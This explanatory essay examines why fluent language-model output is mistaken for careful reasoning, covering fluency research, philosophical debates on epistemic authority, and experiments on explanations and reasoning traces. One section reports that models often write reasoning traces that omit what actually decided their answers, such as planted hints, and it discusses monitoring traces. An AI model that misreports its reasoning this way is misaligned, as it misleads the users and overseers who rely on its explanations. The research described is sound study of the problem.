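# Fluent AI Output Mistaken for Human-Like Reasoning: Risks in Advice and Public Deliberation

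## Fluent language, reasoning and epistemic authority

Large language models write text in reply to requests, and people increasingly use them for advice on health, moral problems and government policy. Their answers tend to be fluent, meaning smooth, orderly and well phrased. The answers give reasons, mention the other side and end on a moderate conclusion. Readers usually assume that a person who writes this way has thought the matter through. Psychologists, philosophers and political scientists have asked whether readers are justified in assuming the same of a model, and what goes wrong in advice and public debate when they assume this without good grounds.

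Suppose a city transport official has to brief the council on a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre. Shopkeepers oppose it, residents along the main roads want it, and the councillors are divided. She asks a language model for a memo and gets four pages within a minute. The memo contains the case for and against the charge, a paragraph on care workers who drive because no bus runs at five in the morning, a caution about evidence from other cities, and a recommendation to introduce the charge with exemptions and review it after two years. It is better written than most of what she reads at work. She now has to decide how much weight to give it, and so far she has little to judge it by except the quality of the writing.

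### How a model comes to write this way

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as a walk on a graph in which each step is a draw from learned probabilities and what looks like a conclusion is only the point where the walk stops.

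The model's probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of human writing, including court judgments, policy papers and careful newspaper columns. From this writing, the model learns the forms in which careful people set out their thinking. Later, people compare alternative answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the model towards answers of that kind. These raters see only the text, not how the model produced it, so they reward the look of a considered answer and as much of the substance as they have the time and knowledge to check. One would expect such training to produce concessions to the other side and measured endings whether or not the model does anything like weighing the arguments.

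Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further. They argue that models follow patterns of continuation in text and do not track truth at all, and that greater scale makes the output more convincing without making the models more knowledgeable. They coin the word "epistemia" to describe what happens when plausible language replaces evaluation and readers feel they know something without having judged it. The concept is useful for describing readers, but the argument about models overreaches. A model draws one token after another whether it writes nonsense or a correct proof, so describing that process does not distinguish the two. Developers also now reward models for answers that a program can verify, such as a solved equation or code that passes its tests. This training does aim at correctness, but only where such checks exist. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) credits it with most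 of the recent progress in model reasoning.

### Three claims that a fluent text brings together

An official who finds the memo impressive will probably accept three claims without noticing that they are separate:

1. The answer is right: the charge would have the effects the memo predicts, and the recommendation is sound.
2. The stated reasons produced the answer. Had the model not taken the care workers into account, it would not have recommended exemptions.
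3. The model weighed the considerations as people would weigh them.

Any of these can hold without the others. A chess program finds the right move without considering the position as a grandmaster does. A pupil can copy a correct answer from a neighbour and make up the working afterwards. A committee can weigh everything carefully and still be wrong.

Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Somebody has to check an answer independently to learn whether it is right. An experimenter can test whether the stated reasons produced the answer by altering one of them and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers who run such tests on the reasoning that models display often find a gap between the stated reasons and what produced the answer. Learning whether a model weighs things as people do requires comparing its judgements with theirs over many cases.

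Human explanations are imperfect evidence of reasoning too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

### Why the inference works among people

Even so, readers have reason to judge a writer's thinking by the writing. Producing four orderly pages on a hard subject takes effort, and someone who has never thought about the subject usually can't do it. Academics rely on writing as evidence of thought as much as anyone. In the comments on *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Eli Alshanetsky agreed with another commenter on "the epistemic value of expert word choice".

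Part of the effect does not depend on argument. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes something in "processing fluency", and clear prose is only one source of it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level and the easy ones significantly more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer reviewed many such studies in *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation* (2009) and found that many sources of ease, from legible type to simple wording, have similar effects on judgement, increasing belief, liking and confidence.

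Oppenheimer's earlier study, *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), is closer to the official's case because it tested how readers judge the writer. Readers thought authors less intelligent when their text was needlessly complex or set in a hard-to-read font. When the difficulty had an obvious and irrelevant cause, however, readers discounted it and even overcorrected. This is mildly encouraging, because readers who keep in mind that a model writes smoothly about everything might discount the smoothness in the same way, though reading a badly printed text is quite different from reading a policy memo.

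People mistakenly credited computer programs with understanding long before the programs could write well. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that searched a typed sentence for keywords and used fixed rules to turn parts of it into a reply. His best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a role he thought suited such a limited program because of what patients assume about therapists. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the therapist knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption and so supplied the understanding that the program lacked. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

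Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much of the human inference survives the move to a model. Let *C* mean that careful thought lies behind a text and *F* that the text is fluent:

$$P(C \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(F \mid C)\,P(C) + P(F \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the official initially gives *C* a probability of 50%. If careful people write fluently 80% of the time and careless people 20%, then 100 memos of each kind will include 80 fluent careful ones and 20 fluent careless ones, so a fluent memo has an 80% chance of having careful thought behind it. Suppose also that a model writes fluently in 98% of the cases where something like careful thought lies behind the text, and in 95% of the cases where it does not. Among 100 texts of each kind, 98 and 95 will be fluent,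 so fluency raises the probability from 50% to about 51%. If she reads the model's text as she reads her colleagues' memos, she will estimate the probability at 80% when the evidence supports about 51%.

The memo may still be good. If the model's record on similar work had already made her 90% confident that the memo was careful work, its fluency would leave her at 90%. On the same figures, a clumsy memo would lower her confidence from 50% to about 29%. She needs a test that careful and careless work pass at different rates. Suppose she looks up the memo's sources, and careful work passes that check 90% of the time and careless work 30%. A pass would then raise her confidence from 50% to 75%. The real rates surely vary with the model and the task. The argument requires only that the model's careful and careless work be fluent at similar rates, which is plausible for policy memos but remains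 an assumption.

### Epistemic authority

Nobody can check everything, so an official does not redo the work of the engineer who certifies a bridge. The official treats the engineer as an epistemic authority, a source whose judgement on some subject others have good reason to accept in place of their own.

The idea comes from political philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate when people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they follow its directives than if they follow their own judgement. The directive then replaces their own weighing of those reasons. Linda Zagzebski applied this structure to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. According to Baril's review of the book, Zagzebski holds that the fact that an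 authority believes something gives me a reason to believe it, and that this reason replaces my other reasons instead of adding to them. The reason is also independent of content, because I would have had equal reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed that. I am justified in relying on the authority by my own conscientious judgement that a belief formed this way is more likely to survive my later reflection than one I work out for myself. By this standard, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

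The argument for replacing my own judgment with an adviser's is simple, even if the idea sounds extreme. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an adviser is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and I am right on 60%, and that our errors are independent. We disagree when exactly one of us is right. That is the adviser in 36% of all cases and me in 6%, so the adviser is right in six out of seven disagreements. Unless I can tell which disagreements I am right about, I should expect to lose accuracy whenever I overrule the adviser.

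Critics reply that people can sometimes tell when not to defer to an AI system. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) accepts that some AI systems qualify as authorities but argues that users should treat their output as one weighty reason among their own. Users should defer by default, except when the question lies outside the system's proven domain, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something the system plausibly did not consider. Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs that help people notice when an expert is failing, such as hesitation and self-doubt. Current chatbots do write hesitant sentences, but they learned those from the same training as the confident ones, so readers cannot take the hesitation at face value either.

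Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes two uses of the term. Some philosophers call a person an authority for someone who merely believes that person to be much better placed on a subject. Others require that the person really be much better placed, so someone who is right 80% of the time is hardly an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Good prose alone can make readers believe that its source is much better placed than they are, even when it is not.

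### The dispute over whether AI can hold it

The standard objection to AI authority is that an authority must know or understand far more about a subject than a novice does, that knowledge and understanding require beliefs, and that language models have none. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, reports a 2025 response by the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who noticed how closely a user's relation to a model resembles a novice's relation to an expert. Hauswald saw three ways to respond: deny models authority, grant them beliefs, or change the definition of authority, which is the option he chose. On his account, deferring to a system means treating its outputs as indicators of truth strong enough to settle what one believes, and the outputs are suitable for this if they stand in a reliable relation to the truth.

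Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this is too broad, because tree rings reliably indicate a tree's age and so would count as epistemic authorities. The objection has less force against anyone who, like Zagzebski, already accepts thermometers as authorities. Bell proposes keeping the existing definitions and reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human witness, wherever the differences between the two do not affect the question.

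Mizrahi argues that models are "bullshit machines", which produce statements without regard for truth, and so deserve no epistemic respect. This seems the weaker of his two arguments. A thermometer has no regard for truth either, and people rightly rely on it. Hauswald's reply, listed by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective (2026), bears the title *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*

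Mizrahi's other argument, that a model cannot take responsibility for its output, matters more in a council chamber. Sparrow et al. (2025) similarly argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. The official accepts that responsibility if she forwards the memo under her own name.

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, asks what kind of belief a person gets from a chatbot. Philosophers have usually distinguished beliefs that come from instruments, such as a fuel gauge, from beliefs that come from testimony. Beliefs from chatbots fit neither category. Chatbots produce statements in ordinary language, which accounts of instruments ignore, but testimony, on the usual view, requires a speaker who intends to inform, who is responsible for the truth of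 what they assert, and whom the hearer can trust as one trusts a person. Freiman also rejects the idea that the people who wrote the training data are the ones testifying, since none of them intended to assert what the chatbot produces. He proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that come from natural-language statements by a non-human source. This category gives no criteria for when to believe a chatbot, a complaint Bell also makes about Freiman's later work. It does help identify the problem, which is that chatbot output looks like testimony and readers respond to it as they would to a person's.

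Other philosophers take positions in between. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise and allow them at most a weak authority in certain contexts, according to the summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that a system need not be an expert to be a potential source of authority, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Much of this disagreement is about terminology. It matters more to the official that the source is reliable on the question she is asking and that she has some way of knowing this. Hauswald, Lange and Zagzebski's thermometers all depend on these conditions.

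### Checkable and contested questions

Some questions have answers that someone can verify independently, as with a proof or a program that must pass tests. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's AI model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, as the Lean and Mathlib communities recorded in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who does not work at Anthropic, confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the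 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Establishing that the theorem is true did not require anyone to judge Claude's prose or find out whether it had weighed different approaches as a number theorist would.

Parts of the congestion memo can also be checked, though less cleanly, such as how far traffic fell in cities that introduced a charge and what the exemptions would cost. But the councillors could agree on every such figure and still vote differently, because they disagree about how much a care worker's extra expense should count against cleaner air on the main roads. That is a contested question, with no established correct answer, on which reasonable people differ because of their values.

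Flechtner argues that success on checkable tasks is no substitute for evidence about contested ones. He notes that researchers who train models on verifiable rewards describe their own success as largely confined to mathematics and programming, and he sees "no principled reason to expect the transfer". That may be a little strong, since a model that can prove hard theorems will probably make fewer errors of arithmetic or logic in a policy memo. But the method of checking does not transfer, because no program can confirm that the official's four pages gave proper weight to the care workers. Without such a checker, developers have to rely on human approval, which brings back the problem of rewarding answers for looking well considered.

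The argument for letting an authority's judgement replace one's own also requires a record of how often the authority has been right, and on contested questions there is no record that all sides accept. Zagzebski still extends authority to moral and religious matters, since her test is whether a belief survives one's own reflection. Baril doubts this extension because reaching such beliefs through one's own understanding may be an important part of living well.

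### Deliberation, citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

For contested public questions, democracies have a different kind of procedure, based on deliberation, in which people exchange reasons and may revise their views in response. The theorists Flechtner follows describe its aim as "meta-consensus" rather than agreement. Meta-consensus is a shared understanding of how the relevant considerations bear on the options. Two councillors who have reached it may still vote on opposite sides, but each can explain what divides them. These theorists also hold that the value of deliberation depends on the variety of perspectives people bring to it, since without real differences there is little to deliberate about.

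A citizens' assembly is a panel of residents chosen by lottery, usually with quotas so that it resembles the population in age, sex and region. Its members hear experts and advocates over several weekends, deliberate in small groups and make recommendations to a government or parliament. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, which had ninety-nine members and a chair, recommended replacing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum in May 2018. An assembly's report may read much like the official's memo, with the same balance and the same acknowledgement of people who stand to lose. Its standing comes from the process behind it, in which residents who would have to live with the result listened to people unlike themselves and sometimes changed their minds. A model can produce text of that form in a minute, whether people use it as a tool in their own discussion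 or include it as a participant.

The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give its members balanced briefing materials, bring them together for moderated small-group discussions and question sessions with competing experts, and then repeat the survey. The second set of answers serves as an estimate of what the wider public would think if it had the same chance to learn and argue. Organisers do not ask participants for a joint recommendation.

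## How explanations change trust in an AI answer

Before deciding how much weight to give the memo, the transport official can ask the model to explain its recommendation. Many chatbots offer an explanation without being asked. Some show a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), which is the text a model generates before its answer. Others show a summary of the trace or write a justification after the answer. Any of these might help her find a mistake or learn how the model arrived at its recommendation, but they might also just make her more confident. Experimenters can separate these effects most easily by using questions with known answers and counting how often people accept a wrong one.

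### An experiment with exam problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied how people judged AI answers that they could not easily check. The questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the advanced entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high-school graduates who could follow the algebra but could rarely solve such problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. They earned $3 for taking part and 25 cents for each correct judgement, which gave them a reason to think about each answer.

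The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five conditions:

- **Answer alone:** the question and the model's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** the answer with R1's full trace.
- **Trace summary:** the answer with a short summary of the trace by another model.
- **One-sided explanation:** the answer with an argument for it. A different model wrote this afterwards, on the instruction to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.
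- **Two-sided explanation:** the answer with reasons why it might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

Their main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were in fact wrong:

$$\text{False trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers judged correct}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}$$

Half the answers were wrong, so a person who accepted them all would score 50%, the same as the average score from tossing a coin.

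| Condition | All answers accepted | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Trace summary | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

### The headline and the tables

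Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they lead people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right. They also write that both "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone, but in their own figures, false trust was highest with the answer alone, and every kind of explanation lowered it. In a footnote, they attribute the high figure to the participants' limited knowledge, but they chose such participants on purpose, and that figure is the baseline for the increase they claim.

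False trust is also an awkward measure, because an explanation can lower it just by getting people to accept more right answers. The share of wrong answers that people accept is a more direct measure of overreliance. It follows from the other figures. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the overall acceptance rate *P* is the average of the rate for right answers, *R*, and the rate for wrong ones, *W*, so *W* = 2*P* − *R*. The paper lists *R* under the name "recall", and the calculation gives:

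- Answer alone: 2 × 57.3 − 60.9 = 53.7%
- Reasoning trace: 2 × 64.5 − 76.0 = 53.0%
- Trace summary: 2 × 58.5 − 64.6 = 52.4%
- One-sided explanation: 2 × 66.0 − 75.0 = 57.0%
- Two-sided explanation: 2 × 57.3 − 67.7 = 46.9%

These differ by up to 1.4 points from the rates in the last column of the table, which the paper reports directly, because the paper gives slightly different values of *R* in different places. On either set of figures, the trace left overreliance unchanged but raised acceptance of right answers from about 60% to 75%. People who saw a trace accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 6 points for people who saw only the answer. The two-sided explanation also produced a difference of 21 points. So the traces seem to have been somewhat informative, although this improvement is also uncertain because each condition had only about 200 judgements.

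The headline claim is better supported for one-sided explanations, which raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% (95% confidence interval 44% to 64%) to 58.0% (48% to 67%). But that is only about four more wrong answers accepted per hundred, and the intervals overlap widely.

The significance tests compare every condition with the two-sided explanation rather than with the answer alone, so they don't settle the question. The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone than with a two-sided explanation (p = 0.032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017). But these are two of fifteen comparisons, and simpler intervals in the same appendix include zero for both. Traces did not differ significantly from two-sided explanations in accuracy or overreliance. Each participant answered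 four questions that everyone received and four drawn at random. Comparing results on the shared questions alone would have removed differences in difficulty, but the researchers report only pooled results for all eight.

The numbers therefore modestly support the claim that people overrely less on two-sided explanations than on one-sided ones, but not the claim that traces increase overreliance.

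The experiment also produced a much firmer result, on whether participants felt an explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Those who had seen an explanation were asked this after each question, and they said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations, 72% of two-sided ones, 64% of summaries and 57% of full traces. Statistical tests strongly support this ranking, with p below 0.001 for one-sided explanations and for traces. Yet the one-sided explanations, which participants rated highest, could not have described how R1 reached its answers, because another model wrote them after R1 had already answered.

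Participants also treated a confusing trace as a strong sign that the answer was wrong, when it was only a weak one. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. The published percentages imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with about 56% of those with unhelpful traces.

### Two-sided explanations as a remedy

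In one example from the experiment, R1 correctly finds the value of an integral. The two-sided explanation gives the derivation as the case for the answer. The case against lists mistakes that someone might have made, such as a wrong sign in the last step, which would have led to a different option. The model writes such a list for every answer, so the presence of objections is not evidence that an answer is wrong. The explanation can help only readers who compare the two cases and notice that one is weak.

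Readers who can do some of the work themselves may benefit most from a two-sided explanation. On problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, their judgements were right 64% of the time with a two-sided explanation and 47% with the answer alone. On problems they could not solve at all, their judgements were right 59% of the time with the full trace, 57% with the two-sided explanation and 47% with the answer alone. These subgroups are small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

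The official's memo gives the case for and against the congestion charge, so she might think it is already two-sided. It resembles the one-sided explanation, though, because all of its concessions lead up to one recommendation and it contains no argument that the recommendation is mistaken. To apply an equivalent remedy, she would have to ask separately why a charge with exemptions might be the wrong choice. Nobody has shown that this would help with a contested question, where an experimenter could not count her mistakes.

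### Length, tone and missing steps

An explanation can raise a reader's confidence through features unrelated to its argument. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Ordinary users never see this probability. Participants read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

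The researchers used two standards. Calibration asks whether confidence matches accuracy. They sorted the judgements into bands by stated confidence and averaged the differences between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of judgements *n* out of a total of *N*:

$$\text{Calibration error} = \sum_{\text{bands}} \frac{n}{N}\,\lvert \text{average confidence} - \text{share correct} \rvert$$

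If someone is 90% confident on average about a band of answers and 60% of them are right, the error for that band is 30 points. Discrimination is the extent to which right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. It is measured by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if the ratings were random.

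People did worse than the models on both standards, differences that Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. On multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by overestimating the models. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants' calibration error was about 29 points, and those who thought they knew the subject did no better than the rest. The models' own probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, while participants did so 59% to 60% of the time. So people who read the explanations got little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt.

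In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The shortest, at about nine words, stated only the answer and a degree of certainty. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest. People were also much less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure".

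Given this sensitivity to wording, the researchers used their existing data to test a possible fix. They kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. Both gaps narrowed in this subset. Hedges chosen this way would depend on the model's confidence, which tracks accuracy.

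The repair did not improve people's own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves after seeing the model's response, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. The repair also requires checking the model's probabilities against known answers, so it does not extend to contested questions. The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps may be larger or smaller today.

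Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closer to the official's situation by using moral judgements. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, an AI verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and a step-by-step explanation. The researchers had checked the explanations for errors, then left some unchanged and put a single flaw into others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

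Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in about 16% of the sound explanations. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Missing steps may still matter most in practice, because they were also the most common flaw in the unaltered explanations that six AI models wrote for similar scenarios. If a memo never considers whether the buses have room for people who stop driving, the official reading it has no sentence to object to.

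AI checkers were also much worse at detecting missing steps than contradictions. Their detection rates for missing steps ranged from 30% to 68% across the six models. Telling the checker to look specifically for omissions raised detection to 90%, but it then also found fault with half of the sound explanations.

Confident wording made readers less critical. With neutral wording, 47% of participants reported an error, compared with 41% when the wording included words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system hardly changed. These percentages appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, although the researchers found the largest effect for missing steps.

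Trust was closely linked to agreement. People who agreed with the verdict said they would trust the system with similar ones, and they were less likely to report a flaw. The experiment does not show whether agreement made them careless or noticing a flaw turned them against the verdict. If agreement does make readers careless, an official who already favours a congestion charge is poorly placed to judge the reasoning of a memo that recommends one.

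### What a reasoning trace is evidence of

All these experiments study readers, but whether a trace deserves their trust is a separate question. It depends partly on whether the trace is what researchers call "faithful", meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer.

In the best-known test, an experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the hint is mentioned in the trace. The design resembles the stockings experiment, where position influenced shoppers who never named it as a reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on models trained to reason at length before answering. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*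 (Jia and Mu, 2026) summarises the result as the models mentioning their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time.

Models also produce unfaithful traces without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which leading models gave inconsistent answers to paired questions, such as "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". Each answer can come with a plausible argument, but the two arguments cannot both be sound, and at least one of the answers probably came from something other than the facts cited for it.

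Jia and Mu tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. They took problems that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved correctly in writing, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The changed step led to a wrong final answer only 4% of the time on school arithmetic, but 41% of the time on a set of hard reasoning problems. Because the kind of change might have explained part of that difference, they also made the same numerical changes to harder, multistep arithmetic, where the rate was 65%. The answer therefore depended on the written steps for hard problems but mostly not for easy ones. A model with extra training in reasoning followed the false steps less often. The test shows whether the written steps influence the answer, which they can do without accurately recording the model's computation.

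Even when some steps matter, a reader may be unable to tell which. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by how much it changed the probability that the model would end on the same answer:

$$\text{Importance} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text so far and this step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The researchers estimated these probabilities by having the model continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the trace contained two similar remarks about a possible error. The first made no difference, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. AI judges who read only the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far worse than was possible using the measurements. The researchers used small models and did not test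 human readers.

Du and colleagues also found that many answers were nearly settled before the written reasoning began. When they turned on reasoning mode in their smallest model, the share of responses likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. In such cases, the written reasoning may look like a search for an answer the model was already likely to give.

Even a faithful reasoning trace, one that reflects how the model decided, does not guarantee a correct answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistent relation between how faithful a trace is and whether the answer is right. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that people treat models as trustworthy partners in decisions because their traces seem faithful, and that unfaithful traces can persuade people too.

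### The defence of incomplete traces

Other researchers think the hint test is too strict. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a model's computation runs along many paths at once, so any account of it in a few sentences must leave things out, and a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the hint test on small Llama and Gemma models, and it classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on those traces, including one that made the model unlearn individual steps to see whether its answer changed. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the traces they could examine this way contained a step that affected the answer, though the rates for Gemma were lower. They also found that a trace could carry part of the hint's influence to the answer without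 mentioning the hint. A later version of the paper includes models trained to reason, and again many of the traces that fail the hint test pass another one.

They also argue, less convincingly, that traces are incomplete because the hint is more likely to be mentioned in at least one of 16 traces than in a single trace. They sampled many traces for each question to calculate this chance, which was close to 90% for Gemma and the professor's hint. But any possible event becomes more likely with more attempts. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A user normally sees one trace. For the two other models, the chance with 16 traces stayed below 50%, and when the hint was in the question's metadata or in marks next to the right options, more attempts hardly raised it.

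The distinction between an incomplete explanation and a false one matters to researchers who want to know how models work, but it is less comforting to someone who has to act on the answer. If a professor's opinion decided the answer, an explanation that omits this leaves out the fact a reader most needs. Participants in the experiment by Park and colleagues were worst at noticing missing steps.

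*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks the more practical question of whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR repeated Anthropic's hint test with mathematics problems that the models could not solve unaided, and added clues that took some working out. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its trace almost always showed the main steps. Traces often failed to acknowledge simple clues, but an automatic detector could still usually tell from the trace that the model had used one. METR suggests thinking of the trace as a scratchpad for work the model cannot do in one go, rather than as a report on its thinking.

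This agrees with what Jia and Mu found on hard problems and gives developers a good reason to keep reading traces, but it helps the official less. METR's detector had to recognise one known kind of behaviour in problems with definite answers, whereas she wants to know whether the memo treated the care workers and the residents fairly. A model may not need a scratchpad to write a balanced paragraph about them. She also may not see the scratchpad, because Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the trace. A summary can omit steps from the full trace, so METR's findings about full traces do not apply to the text she sees.

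## Following an AI adviser: puzzles, medical questions and policy questions

In most of the experiments on explanations, participants had to judge an answer that the researchers gave them. The transport official has more freedom, because she can decide whether to use the model, how many questions to ask, what to tell it about her city and whether to ignore its answers. Three studies from 2026 gave people some of this freedom and examined the conclusions they reached about logic puzzles, medical complaints and public policies.

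### Puzzles with a hidden error rate

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments (with hypotheses fixed in advance), covering 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person's attempt at one puzzle. They used seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions often lead people to a quick wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

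Participants with access to AI could open a chat window next to each puzzle and consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the right answer on some trials, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short justification. Because the researchers dictated the answers, the model's age matters little. Participants were free to ignore the chat window or reject the model's answer.

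In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked without AI and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 had access to the assistant. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% of those on which it was set to answer incorrectly. These figures include the many puzzles for which they never opened the chat. Their average confidence in their answers was 77%, compared with 65% for people without AI, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

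Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", where people hand part of a task to a tool but keep thinking about the result, as they might with a calculator.

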